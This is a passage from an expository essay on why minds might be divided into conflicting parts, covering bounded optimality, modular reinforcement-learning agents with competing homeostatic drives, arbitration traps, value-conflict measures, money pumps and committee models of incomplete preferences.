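Economists sometimes build the narrow aims in from the start. Brocas and Carrillo (2012) treat the brain as an organisation in which a coordinator divides limited resources among competing systems that perform different tasks. Each system knows how much it needs, but the coordinator does not. The best arrangement caps what each system can have, and lowers the cap when the other system asks for more. The cap makes sense because a system that cares only about its own task has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Systems with a shared aim could report their needs truthfully. The model is a good account of how a brain might manage selfish parts, but it doesn't explain why a brain would have them.

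A commenter on the forum post *Selection processes for subagents* attributes the appearance of selfish parts to limited attention. A whole future is too complicated to hold in mind, so people think about one aspect at a time, and the same future can seem attractive or unpleasant depending on the aspect they consider. On this view, calling these preferences subagents means treating them as if they were people. The limit and the wavering are both real, but a single mind that considered different aspects of a plan at different times would waver in the same way.

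### The best program for a limited machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) gives a general way to think about the fish's mistake. An older ideal of rationality asked an agent always to take the best action given what it knew, which no bounded agent can manage. Russell and Subramanian proposed to judge the agent's program instead. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that the same machine could run would score higher on average in the same environment. In symbols, the best program is

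l* = the l in L(M) for which V(l, M, E) is highest,

where M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V is the average score.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail against a deadline. A slow way of reading addresses makes fewer errors, but it is useless if the letter has gone by before the machine finishes, so the best program may use a quicker method that makes more errors.

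The fish with two cells is bounded optimal even though it sometimes swims out at a loss, and correcting that mistake would make it worse off. If the food cell fired only at 7, the fish would rightly stay at home when food was 5 and danger 6, but it would also stay at home when danger was only 3, and miss 2 points. Its total would fall from 19 to 18. Someone who examined the food cell alone and concluded that it fired too easily would be wrong to adjust it. Similarly, the magazine Nautilus describes models of many interacting agents in which improving each agent's memory helped the group up to a point, then made it do worse.

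*Cognition and Emotion* (2010) gives a similar account of feelings in mammals. An animal that tried to maximise a single score directly would need far more information, time and computing power than it has. Emotions give it rough, general standards for judging situations, so it doesn't have to make a fresh calculation for each one. These standards could clash. A young fox at the mouth of its den may be both curious and afraid, whereas a complete calculation would have given it one answer.

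Time pressure can also lead to divided designs. In an example from *Selection processes for subagents*, an animal meets a predator and must fight or flee, but doesn't know how strong the predator is. Suppose judging its strength and preparing either response each take one second. An animal that judges first and then prepares needs two seconds, while one that uses separate parts of its brain to prepare both responses as it judges needs only one. With more time, a single planner could do the work of the separate parts.

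The animal can't follow both parts' plans at once, but the parts don't have to fight for control, because a simple switch can pick a plan once the predator's strength is clear. *Compromising with Compulsion*, another forum post, argues that time pressure leads a mind to develop separate strategies for separate situations, and that these "behave much like different agents". In that account, though, the mind commits to one strategy until the situation is over. Such a mind resembles the fragmented one David Lewis described more than it resembles a stickleback at the boundary of its territory.

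A boundedly optimal agent may or may not have internal conflict. The best mail sorter, for example, may use a single method of reading with nothing to oppose it. Even a tight limit may leave many good designs. In *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, Ma and Hermundstad limited programs to at most five memory states and still found a quarter of a million that did well at a foraging task with changing conditions, though not all were optimal. A similar search could test how unusual Livnat and Pippenger's result is by counting how many of the best programs for a task have conflicting parts.

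### Advisers that disagree

Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, consider a different weakness of living things, harmful mutations that build up over generations. They compare two three-module designs. In the unitary design, the modules are so closely connected that a mutation in any of them changes what the animal does. In the hierarchical design, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and the third carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own setting.

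Suppose the best day for a bird to migrate is day 100. One adviser recommends day 100, but a mutation makes the other recommend day 120. If the third module's setting is day 105, it chooses day 100, and the bird leaves on time even though its advisers disagree.

The hierarchical design can therefore survive damage that would change the behaviour of the unitary one. Suppose each of the three modules independently has a one-in-ten chance of carrying a harmful mutation. The unitary design is safe only if all three are sound, which is true of about 73% of animals. The hierarchical design needs only two sound modules, which about 97% of animals have. Bisin and Iantchev prove that, in a stable environment, a population with the hierarchical design grows faster in the long run. Much of this population has internal conflict, but only a tiny fraction behaves differently because of it.

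Here the conflict does not benefit the animal, but it survives natural selection because the third module makes it harmless. The advisers also have the same aim, since a sound adviser of either kind recommends whatever is best for the animal. They are more like the edge-finders in Minsky's robot than like Builder and Wrecker. In Edge's *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman similarly describes the brain as a democracy of parties that all believe they know how to solve the problem.

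In Bisin and Iantchev's model, conflict becomes useful when the environment changes in ways the animals can't detect, because it makes them behave differently from one another. Suppose wet and dry years alternate, and an animal leaves 2 offspring if its behaviour suits the year and 0.4 if it doesn't. If all the animals behave alike, the population is multiplied by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 every two years and dies out. If half behave in each way, they average 1.2 offspring every year, and the population grows by 44% in two years. This advantage belongs to the population, and it doesn't require inner conflict. The population would do equally well if each animal had one fixed habit, provided that different animals had different habits.

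Bisin and Iantchev discuss two other economic models, one by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin and the other by Nick Netzer, in which people have several selves that do not conflict in the environment where they evolved. In these models, the conflict people experience today is a remnant of the past, which would fit the view that conflict is a passing stage. In a model by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, conflict is useful, but only because people cannot fully observe the state of their environment.

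### Genes, neurons and neighbours

All these models start from an animal, or a population, with one overall interest. Some biologists think the genes inside a single animal have different interests, which could set the animal against itself. W. D. Hamilton wrote in 1987 that we are "not even in principle the consistent wholes" that some philosophers would have us be. Robert Trivers went further and said each of us literally has a maternal self and a paternal self.

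In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, Spurrett explains the reasoning with an example from the biologist David Haig. Bob has a half-sister, Maddy, who shares his mother but not his father. Bob can give Maddy a benefit of 3 by giving up 1 himself, both measured in chances to reproduce. A gene that Bob inherited from his mother has a one-in-two chance of also being in Maddy, so on average it gains 1.5 and loses 1. A gene from his father is not in Maddy, so it gains nothing and loses 1. Helping Maddy therefore promotes the spread of the genes Bob inherited from his mother and hinders the spread of those from his father.

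If genes had the same effects whichever parent they came from, this difference could not influence behaviour. Each gene would have a one-in-four chance of being in Maddy, so its average gain from helping would be only 0.75, and selection would work against helping. But some genes in mammals carry chemical marks that make them more or less active depending on which parent they came from, and many of these genes are active in the brain. Researchers have also made mouse embryos in which some cells had genetic material from only one parent. Extra cells of maternal origin led to smaller bodies and larger brains, and extra cells of paternal origin had the opposite effects. The effect on body size fits the theory well, because taking more food from the mother benefits the father's genes more than hers. The effect on brains is harder to interpret.

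Spurrett accepts that the genes conflict but doubts that the person must be in conflict too. He denies that the genetic conflict predicts inconsistent behaviour, and thinks it unlikely to produce subagents that represent each parent's genes. He finds it more plausible that genes could exploit the brain's existing division of labour, so that some of its systems come to serve one side. One reason to share his doubts is that two sets of genes pushing a foetus's growth in opposite directions may settle on a stable intermediate size.

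Livnat and Pippenger's result weakens the case for the genetic explanation, because it means that feeling torn is not in itself evidence of conflict between genes. Comparing species might help to decide whether inner conflict comes from genes or from limits on the brain. If parents mate for life, their offspring have no half-siblings, which removes much of the reason for conflict between maternal and paternal genes. The genetic explanation therefore predicts less inner conflict in such species, while limits on the brain should affect them as much as any other species.

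The philosopher Daniel Dennett looks for rival interests among brain cells. In remarks reproduced in *dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, he notes that when people wear a blindfold for eight weeks, their visual cortex begins to adapt to touch. He suggests thinking of neurons as tiny unemployed agents looking for work, and asking "what's in it for them?" This may be a helpful way to think about how the brain reorganises itself. But the neurons in one brain have almost the same genes and no descendants of their own, so their competition doesn't give them separate evolutionary interests of the kind Bob's genes have.

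Conflict within the human mind also has social causes. *‘To do or not to do’?* argues that living in society requires people to restrain impulses they share with other animals, while the older brain systems behind those impulses remain at full strength. It concludes that the resulting conflicts are inevitable. That is true for a brain that evolved by adding new systems to old ones, but the argument would not apply to a mind designed from scratch. Trivers has suggested that people also hide some of their desires from themselves because this makes it easier to hide them from others. Someone who sincerely denies being ambitious is more convincing than someone who is lying. The part of the mind that explains a person's behaviour would then have no access to some of the motives behind it, and could easily clash with them.

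Hiding desires can explain conflicts about ambition, sex or status, where a person has a reputation to protect. It doesn't explain as well why Ruth is torn between sleep and her report when she is alone late at night, since she doesn't need to hide either desire. The stickleback also stops at the boundary and digs, though it doesn't have to explain itself to anyone.

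## A learning agent with several needs

Biologists can only guess what each part of a stickleback's brain is for, but the designer of an artificial agent can decide this by choosing what each part learns from. A group at Princeton University built an agent whose parts were given separate aims in this way, and compared it with an agent that has a single aim.

Both agents used *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent starts with little knowledge of its surroundings, tries actions, and receives a number called a reward after each one. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives the agent's objective as the sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the next reward, R₁ is the one after it, and γ is a *discount* below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81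 if it comes two steps later. For every action it could take, the agent estimates a Q-value, which is the reward it expects at once plus the discounted rewards it expects afterwards. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and corrects its estimates as rewards arrive.

### One learner or four

An animal has to keep its water, energy and temperature close to healthy levels, a task known as homeostasis. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) simulates a simple version of this task. The agent lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. It can step in four directions and sees only the resource levels in the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. It also senses four bodily variables, one for each resource. Each variable starts at 0.5 and has a target of 5. It rises when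 the agent steps onto a square that holds its resource, and it falls by 0.004 with every step. If an agent reached all its targets and then found no more resources, its variables would fall to zero after 1,250 steps. Staying near one resource lets the other three variables run down. Each agent lives only once, for 30,000 steps, and has to learn during that time.

The single learner is a neural network that estimates Q-values. Its reward comes from a formula by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, whose approach Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review. The formula first measures the agent's *drive*, which is how far its body is from its targets. The reward is the amount by which drive falls from one step to the next, so a meal is worth more to a hungry agent than to a full one. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four variables from their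 targets, the drive in the Princeton experiment is

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴).

The modular agent has four smaller networks, one for each variable. Each module receives the same input as the single learner, but its reward depends only on its own variable, so its drive is d². Each module assigns a value to each of the four possible steps. The agent adds the four values for each step and takes the step with the highest total. Adding the values favours compromise, as it did for Tyrrell's animal, which went east because it could both eat and drink there.

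These modules really do have narrow aims, whereas the example of the two-celled fish left open whether its parts did. The water module learns nothing from eating, and it will keep voting for water even when that harms the agent as a whole.

The researchers gave each agent about 1.09 million adjustable numbers. They searched for the settings that worked best for the single learner, including a discount of 0.5, and used them for both agents. They scored each agent by adding up the distances of its four variables from their targets and averaging that total over the second half of its life.

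Learning agents normally explore by making some random moves, so that they find options they would otherwise miss. In one experiment, the agents began by moving entirely at random and gradually or abruptly changed to making only 1% of their moves at random, with the change taking between one step and 10,000. The single learner did better when the change took longer. The modular agent did about equally well whatever the length, and when the change took one step it matched or beat the best single learners.

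In another experiment, the researchers fixed the fourth variable at 20, a level the networks had never encountered, for the second half of the agents' lives. Across 50 agents of each kind, the modular ones kept their other three variables steady, while the single learners lost control of theirs and did not clearly recover. The single learners had also taken longer to reach stable levels, because they first overshot their targets.

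The group's fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested the two designs in various environments. The modular agents again explored without being told to and coped with a changing world. They also continued to do well as the number of needs grew. The study suggests that the same principles may explain why people have so often described humans as made up of several selves.

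### Where the exploration comes from

An agent that always returns to the best place it knows may never find a better one. Random moves are a poor solution, since an agent that makes only 1% of its moves at random will hardly ever make enough of them in a row to get far.

Competition between modules produces more sustained movement. Suppose the water module has learned that a square is good and votes to stay there. As the agent's water level approaches its target, the module has less to gain, and its votes affect the totals less. The food module's votes then take the agent to squares that the water module's votes would never have led to. Every module updates its estimates after every step, regardless of which module's votes decided it, so the water module may learn of a better source of water while the agent is looking for food. Dulberg and colleagues describe this as exploitation for one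 module and exploration for another.

A single learner also gets hungry, so it has the same reason to leave the water. But it has to learn from one combined reward which squares help with which need, and a mistaken estimate can keep it in place until a random step exposes the mistake. In the modular agent, a mistake by one module matters less if the other three can outweigh it. The 2022 paper offers its account of exploration as a hypothesis. The 2023 study reports supporting analysis and attributes the modular agent's robustness partly to a more efficient representation of the task.

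The layout of the grid also helped, because the resources lay around separate spots and different needs drew the agent to different places. If food and water were always found together, the two modules would send the agent to the same place, and it would have much less reason to wander.

An agent with a single aim can also explore this way. In bootstrapped DQN, several value estimates learn about the same reward from different samples of the agent's experience. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) mentions this method as a way to encourage exploration. The estimates disagree because each has learned from different evidence, much as Minsky's edge-finders disagreed about a block. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) puts an arbiter over a varied set of such learners so that an agent can adapt to new tasks without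 losing what it learned from old ones. In these designs, disagreement about how to reach a goal serves a purpose that disagreement between goals served in the Princeton agent.

### Three foods at a junction

Princeton-style modules can also leave an agent stuck. Suppose the agent stands at a junction with three arms, each with a piece of food one step away. Each piece is worth 1 and has its own module, and the discount factor is 0.9. The modules learn by Q-learning, in which each module values an action as if that module would control every later move.

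| Module | Value of staying | Value of stepping to food A |
|---|---|---|
| Food A | 0.9 | 1 |
| Food B | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Food C | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Total | 2.7 | 2.62 |

If the agent stays, the value for each module is 0.9, which assumes that the agent will get that module's food on the next move, so the total is 2.7. If the agent steps to A, it gets 1 at once, but the food at B and C comes two steps later, since the agent has to come back first. That food is worth 0.81 at each place, so the total is 2.62. By symmetry, stepping to B or C has the same total. The agent therefore stays, and since nothing has changed by the next turn, it stays again and never eats.

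A single planner would eat one piece, return to the junction, eat the second, return, and eat the third. That is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.656, or about 2.47, the most any agent could get. Both totals in the table are higher because they add up forecasts that cannot all come true. After a turn of waiting, one module forecasts a move to A, another a move to B, and the third a move to C.

Laroche and colleagues trace the mistake to the order of the calculation. Each module picks its own best plan before the arbiter adds up the values. This sum is never lower than the value of the best joint plan, and it is too high wherever the modules' plans call for different next actions. Laroche and colleagues call a place that holds an agent in this way an *attractor*, and they compare the stuck agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old puzzle that dies because it cannot choose between food and water. Choosing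 at random would save the donkey but not the agent at the junction, because staying has a higher value than every other option. Making one of the foods more attractive would help only if it were worth more than 1.8.

With only two foods the trap disappears, since staying then scores 1.8 and stepping scores 1.81. An agent that entered one arm by accident would eat the food there and go on to collect the rest. If there are *k* foods on *k* arms, staying scores *k*γ and stepping scores 1 + (*k* − 1)γ², so the agent is stuck whenever the discount is above 1/(*k* − 1). Adding foods makes the trap worse by lowering this limit, which is 0.5 with three foods and one third with four. The Princeton agent had four needs and a discount of 0.5, high enough to trap it at a junction with four arms. Its own world was different, because its needs grew while it waited and its resources never ran out, so its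 success there with a growing number of needs does not guarantee success in a world with such junctions.

Laroche and colleagues saw the trap in the game Pac-Boy. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, gains 1 point for each fruit, and loses 10 points for touching either of two ghosts. Every place where fruit could appear had its own module. With a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there, moving only when a ghost came close.

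Lowering the discount to 0.4 fixed this, and Pac-Boy then played almost perfectly. But a low discount makes an agent short-sighted. A fruit ten steps away is worth 0.35 with a discount of 0.9 and about 0.0001 with one of 0.4. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the short-sighted modules could no longer detect distant fruit reliably.

### Modules that predict the whole agent

Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already offered a better remedy in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Like the Princeton agent, theirs had modules with separate rewards and an arbiter that added up their values. They showed that the agent as a whole can reach the best possible behaviour if its modules learn by Sarsa, while Q-learning modules lead it to worse behaviour. Sarsa, named for the state, action, reward, next state and next action it uses at each step, values an action by what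 the agent actually goes on to do.

While the agent keeps waiting at the junction, it gets no food, so modules of this kind soon learn a value for staying that falls towards 0. A step to any food still brings 1, so the agent moves. Once it has learned to eat A, B and C in that order, the three modules value the first step at 1, 0.81 and 0.656, which add up to the correct total of 2.47. Waiting one turn would be worth 0.9 × 2.47, or 2.22, so the agent has no reason to wait.

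Laroche and colleagues developed a related method, called "empathic", in which each module predicts what the arbiter will choose next. They proved that the agent reaches the overall optimum if every module observes the whole situation. The guarantee does not hold if each module observes only its own fruit and the player's position, because it then lacks the information to predict how the other fruits will affect the player's moves. They still used such limited modules in Pac-Boy, and the agent played almost perfectly with a discount factor of 0.9, although it sometimes had trouble collecting the last fruits.

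Switching the modules from Q-learning to Sarsa makes their forecasts compatible. With Q-learning, the forecasts conflict because each module assumes that it will choose every later action. With Sarsa, the water module predicts how much water the whole agent will get and the food module predicts how much food, and both can be right. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses Q-decomposition in this way, to help an agent learn a single overall reward by estimating its components separately. The modules may still rank the next step differently, but only because some steps bring more water and others more food, a trade-off that a single learner also faces. The version of the design that provably reaches the optimum therefore has less conflict between its modules.

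The votes also have to be on the same scale. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a 5 × 5 grid. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it, the rabbit performed worse. They solved this with an arbiter that learns which module to follow in each situation. The arbiter has its own reward, which is 1 when the rabbit eats, 0.5 when it only stays safe, and 0 when it meets the wolf. Rescaling a module's rewards then made no difference. But someone has to write the arbiter's reward, which is a single score for the whole rabbit. The modules' rewards could be on different scales only because the arbiter had this unified aim.

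### Would a better single learner close the gap?

The modular agent adds up the outputs of its four networks, so together they form one function that takes in a situation and gives a value for each possible step. A large enough single network could compute the same function. The Princeton result therefore shows only that one kind of single learner did not learn to behave as well in 30,000 steps, not that a unified agent is unable to.

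That difference could be decisive for an animal, because it has to survive while it learns. Separate modules can also reduce how much there is to learn. Simpkins and Isbell point out that the rabbit, wolf and food can be arranged in 25³, or 15,625, ways, but one module needs only the 625 arrangements of rabbit and wolf, and another only the 625 arrangements of rabbit and food. They report that a modular Sarsa learner had already beaten a single Sarsa learner on this task. Dulberg and colleagues' modules did not have this advantage, because each saw everything, but they still won.

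But the two Princeton agents also learned from different rewards, which makes the 2022 comparison harder to interpret. Suppose the agent is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, with its other needs met. A meal that makes up the food shortage earns the food module a reward of 1, but it earns the single learner only about 0.06, because its drive falls from √82 to √81. Yoshida and colleagues note that with such formulas, a strong need can suppress the value of satisfying a different one. This may be sensible for an animal dying of thirst, but it puts the single learner at a disadvantage in an experiment that scores agents by adding up their shortfalls.

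The handicap becomes extreme when one variable is stuck at 20, 15 away from its target. If that variable stays in the formula, it adds 15⁴, or 50,625, to the sum under the square root. The single learner then gets a reward of about 0.002 for making up a shortage of 1 unit in another variable, compared with 1 if all its other needs were met. The food module still gets 1. The single learner may have lost control because its reward had almost vanished, and a single learner with a different reward might have kept control. A cleaner test would give the single learner the sum of the four modules' rewards, so that both agents would have the same overall aim.

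The single learner also explored only by making random moves. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that an agent with bodily needs could explore better if it were also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. A single learner with that added reward would be a stronger opponent.

Later research offers only indirect evidence on these points. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a single learner that manages two resources, which shows that the task is possible without modules, though two needs are easier to manage than four. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* found that agents with more specialised modules were better at learning a navigation task and handling new versions of it. Those modules had different functions but served the same goal, so dividing up a network can help without conflict between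 its parts.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite the Princeton studies in support of keeping objectives separate. They accept that a fixed formula can combine many needs into a single score, but they object that some needs act as limits. Suppose foraging carries a 2% risk of death each day, resting carries none, and an animal must keep its average risk to 1%. Its best policy is to forage on half of its days. An agent that maximises a reward always has a best policy with no randomness, so no such reward can express this goal exactly. This is a good reason to doubt that every goal is a score, but it doesn't require rival modules, because one planner could keep track of both the food and the limit.

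Laroche and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes closer to explaining why modules help. They placed five fruits on a 5 × 5 grid and calculated two values for each position: the true value of the best joint plan, and the sum of five modules' values, each calculated as if that module alone controlled the agent. An agent that acted on the exact figures did far better with the true values. But when the researchers trained the same kind of network to estimate each set from 1,000 examples, the network that learned the modules' overoptimistic values collected fruit more efficiently, even when it learned only their sum and had no modules inside it. Those values are easy to learn because they depend only on the distance to each fruit, whereas the true value depends on the best of the 120 orders in which an agent could visit five fruits. An agent with little experience may therefore do better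 with the simpler values, but one that has learned the true values accurately would do worse if it switched back to the simpler ones.

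## Competing values, from a loaf of bread to money pumps

The designer of a learning agent can choose what each module values and how to add up the modules' votes. People already have values, and it is often unclear how well those values fit together. Phil Goetz's 2010 post on the forum LessWrong offers a way to measure this. Goetz gives each value a strength between 0 and 1. He gives each pair of values a correlation between −1 and +1, which is high if the two usually recommend the same behaviour. The internal conflict of the whole set is then

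conflict = −(the sum, over all pairs, of strength × strength × correlation).

Lower scores mean less conflict. Two values at full strength score −1 if they always agree and +1 if they always disagree.

Goetz argued against proposals to give a powerful AI the average of many people's values. His example has three values, A, B and C. B agrees with both A and C (correlation +1), but A and C oppose each other (−1).

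| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Another person | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Their average | ½ | 1 | ½ | −0.75 |

Each person avoids the clash between A and C by not caring about one of them. Averaging their values gives A and C a weight of ½ each, which adds ½ × ½ = 0.25 to the score.

Goetz proves more generally that the average of several people's values has the same score as the mean score of mixtures that take each value from a randomly chosen person. In the example, A can come from either person and so can C, which gives four equally likely mixtures. Three of them score −1 and the one with neither A nor C scores 0, so the mean is −0.75. If real people's values fit together better than random mixtures do, averaging makes the fit worse.

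The example has a small flaw, because no three values can have these correlations. If A always agrees with B, and B always agrees with C, then A must always agree with C. But correlations of ½, ½ and −½ are possible, and using them only halves every score.

A more serious problem is that agreement between some values can cancel out conflict between others. Someone who holds all three values at full strength also scores −1, because B's agreement with A and C offsets the conflict between A and C. This person is torn whenever A and C lead to different choices, yet gets the same score as the two people who are never torn.

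### A large, cheap loaf

A commenter on the post raised a simpler objection. A shopper wants a large, cheap loaf of bread. Large loaves usually cost more, so the shopper's two values favor different loaves, and Goetz's score counts this as conflict. But it would be silly for the shopper to start preferring small or expensive loaves just to improve the score.

A utility function lets a shopper who wants bread to be both large and cheap choose a loaf without changing either preference. Suppose the shop sells 400 grams of bread for $2, 800 grams for $3 and 1,200 grams for $5.50, and each 100 grams is worth 50 cents to the shopper. After subtracting the price, the loaves are worth 0, $1 and 50 cents, so the shopper buys the middle one. If the price of the largest loaf falls to $4.50, the shopper will buy that one instead.

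Another participant suggested asking why the shopper wants a large loaf. If it is to make fewer trips to the shop, several small loaves in the freezer will do as well. This works when one value serves another, but the shopper may simply want both things.

Goetz replied that he thought more conflict was worse, but not that people could or should eliminate all of it. He added that moral values, like those of his Christian soldier, are more likely to take the form of absolute rules. Suppose someone believes it is always wrong to lie and always wrong to betray a friend, and a violent man asks where the friend is hiding. If silence would give the friend away, every option breaks a rule, and the rules provide no way to weigh one against the other. His critic answered that Goetz seemed to be giving up his claim in simple cases and keeping it in cases too complicated for anyone to understand.

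Absolute rules do create a conflict, unlike the bread example. The person could rank the rules or add exceptions, but either way they would have to accept that at least one rule was not absolute.

Even so, it doesn't follow that people should choose values that conflict less. One participant pointed out that if the aim were easily satisfied values, a person could give every outcome an infinite score and be content whatever happened. Another gave the example of abortion, where one side gives great weight to the fetus and little to the hardship a ban would cause women, and the other side does the reverse. Someone who averaged their views would give both concerns some weight and feel more torn than either side. But each side's consistency may come partly from bias, such as reluctance to admit the downsides of a policy it supports. If so, the person who feels torn may have the more accurate view.

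### Paying to go round in circles

Some preferences are bad by the standards of the person who has them. Suppose Ruth prefers mushroom pizza to pepperoni, pepperoni to pineapple, and pineapple to mushroom, and will pay a cent to swap her slice for one she prefers. She has a slice of mushroom. A trader gives her pineapple for the mushroom and a cent, then pepperoni for the pineapple and a cent, then mushroom for the pepperoni and a cent. Ruth has made three swaps that she considered improvements, but she has the slice she started with and three cents less, and a thousand rounds would cost her $30.

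This is a money pump, which takes money from someone with circular preferences, much as a Dutch book takes money from someone with contradictory beliefs. No utility function can represent Ruth's preferences, because mushroom would need a higher number than pepperoni, pepperoni a higher one than pineapple, and pineapple a higher one than mushroom.

People do sometimes have preferences like these. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

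| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Seventeen students preferred partner X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Nobody had the opposite cycle, which suggests that these were not random mistakes. X is better than Y in intelligence and money, Y is better than Z in intelligence and looks, and Z is better than X in looks and money. In each pair, the seventeen students chose the partner who was better on two of the three attributes, which matches the result of majority rule with one vote per attribute.

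In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet discovered that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when every voter's preferences are consistent. Kornai points out in *Euclidean automata* (2014) that if each part of a mind had its own utility function, as in a model based on Minsky's theory, the mind's circular preferences would be Condorcet's paradox among its parts. Kornai also recalls a case from the early days of cybernetics in which rats deprived of both food and sex preferred sex to exploring, exploring to food, and food to sex.

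But a cycle can arise without voters. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) imagined three job applicants whose scores for intelligence are 2, 3 and 4 and whose scores for experience are 6, 4 and 2. Suppose an employer prefers the more intelligent of two applicants if their intelligence scores differ by more than one point, and otherwise prefers the more experienced. The first applicant then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The employer follows a single rule, which is fairly sensible if a one-point difference could be due to chance. So May's cycles do not show that his students had rival parts.

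May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory does not describe people's preferences even approximately. His experiment alone is weak evidence for this, since 45 of the 62 students had no cycle. But Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, reports that in sixty years of experiments people have departed from the theory, especially when choosing between risks, and often in ways that make intuitive sense. A cycle may also do little harm. The students with cycles lost nothing, because nobody charged them to exchange one partner for another.

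### A committee with vetoes

A majority vote between attributes can lead to a cycle of swaps because it can approve a swap that is worse on one attribute. If being worse on any one attribute were enough to veto a swap, a student would stay with whichever partner came first, since every swap is worse on at least one. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) examines agents with this kind of veto.

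One of his examples is a pizza committee with two members. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. Both must agree to any change. They will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and swap that for one with both. But they will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, because one of them would object.

No trader can money-pump this committee. Every swap it accepts makes at least one member better off and leaves neither worse off, so a series of swaps can never bring it back where it started but with less money.

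The committee has *incomplete preferences*. It does not rank pepperoni and mushroom, but it does not consider them equally good. Elliott Thornley explains the difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, so an extra dollar in either pot decides the choice. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. A utility function can represent indifference by giving two options the same number. It cannot do this for the egg and the album, because the album would have to get the same number as the egg alone and the same number as the egg with a dollar, but the egg with a dollar is better and must get a higher number than the egg alone.

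Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options as long as they contain no cycles, though some preferences require more than two members. The same method works for preferences that depend on how the agent reached its current situation, such as those of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He suggests that humans behave roughly like a committee whose members each maximise their own utility, which would give the idea of inner subagents a theoretical basis.

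This is weaker support for Minsky than it may seem. A person may have no preference between the egg and the album because they know too little about either or have not thought about the choice. The mathematics would represent this person as a committee too, even if nothing in their head resembled its members. The mathematics shows that a committee can describe such preferences, but we would need other evidence that a committee produces them.

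### Why the committee should merge

Vetoes can block gains as well as losses. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection to Wentworth and retells their argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). In the dialogue, Alice and Bob know that they will be offered one of two trades, with equal probability. Either Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, or Bob gains a million and Alice loses one. If each vetoes any trade that costs them money, neither trade can go through. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each can expect to gain about half a million dollars.

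The same thing happens with smaller stakes. In this table, the first number in each pair is the change in one member's utility and the second is the change in the other's.

| Policy | If the first trade comes | If the second trade comes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vetoes | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Accept either trade | (+3, −1) | (−1, +3) | (+1, +1) |

If both members give up their vetoes in advance, each gets more utility on average. Each member looks only at their own average, so nobody has to compare one member's utility with the other's.

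After the agreement, the committee behaves like a single agent that maximises the sum of the two utilities. Each trade raises the sum by 2, so this agent would accept both. It would also accept both if it weighted the members unequally, as long as the larger weight was less than three times the smaller.

Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that committees with vetoes generally have a reason to merge. In their example, John and David share a pizza and rate the toppings as follows:

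| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If both give up these vetoes, they still end up with anchovy half the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom the other half, which raises the average to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

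The bargain can fail if one kind of offer is more common. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is three in four, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding chance to the contract. John gives up his veto completely, but David gives up his with only a one in three chance. They again have anchovy as often as before, and both are better off by 0.25.

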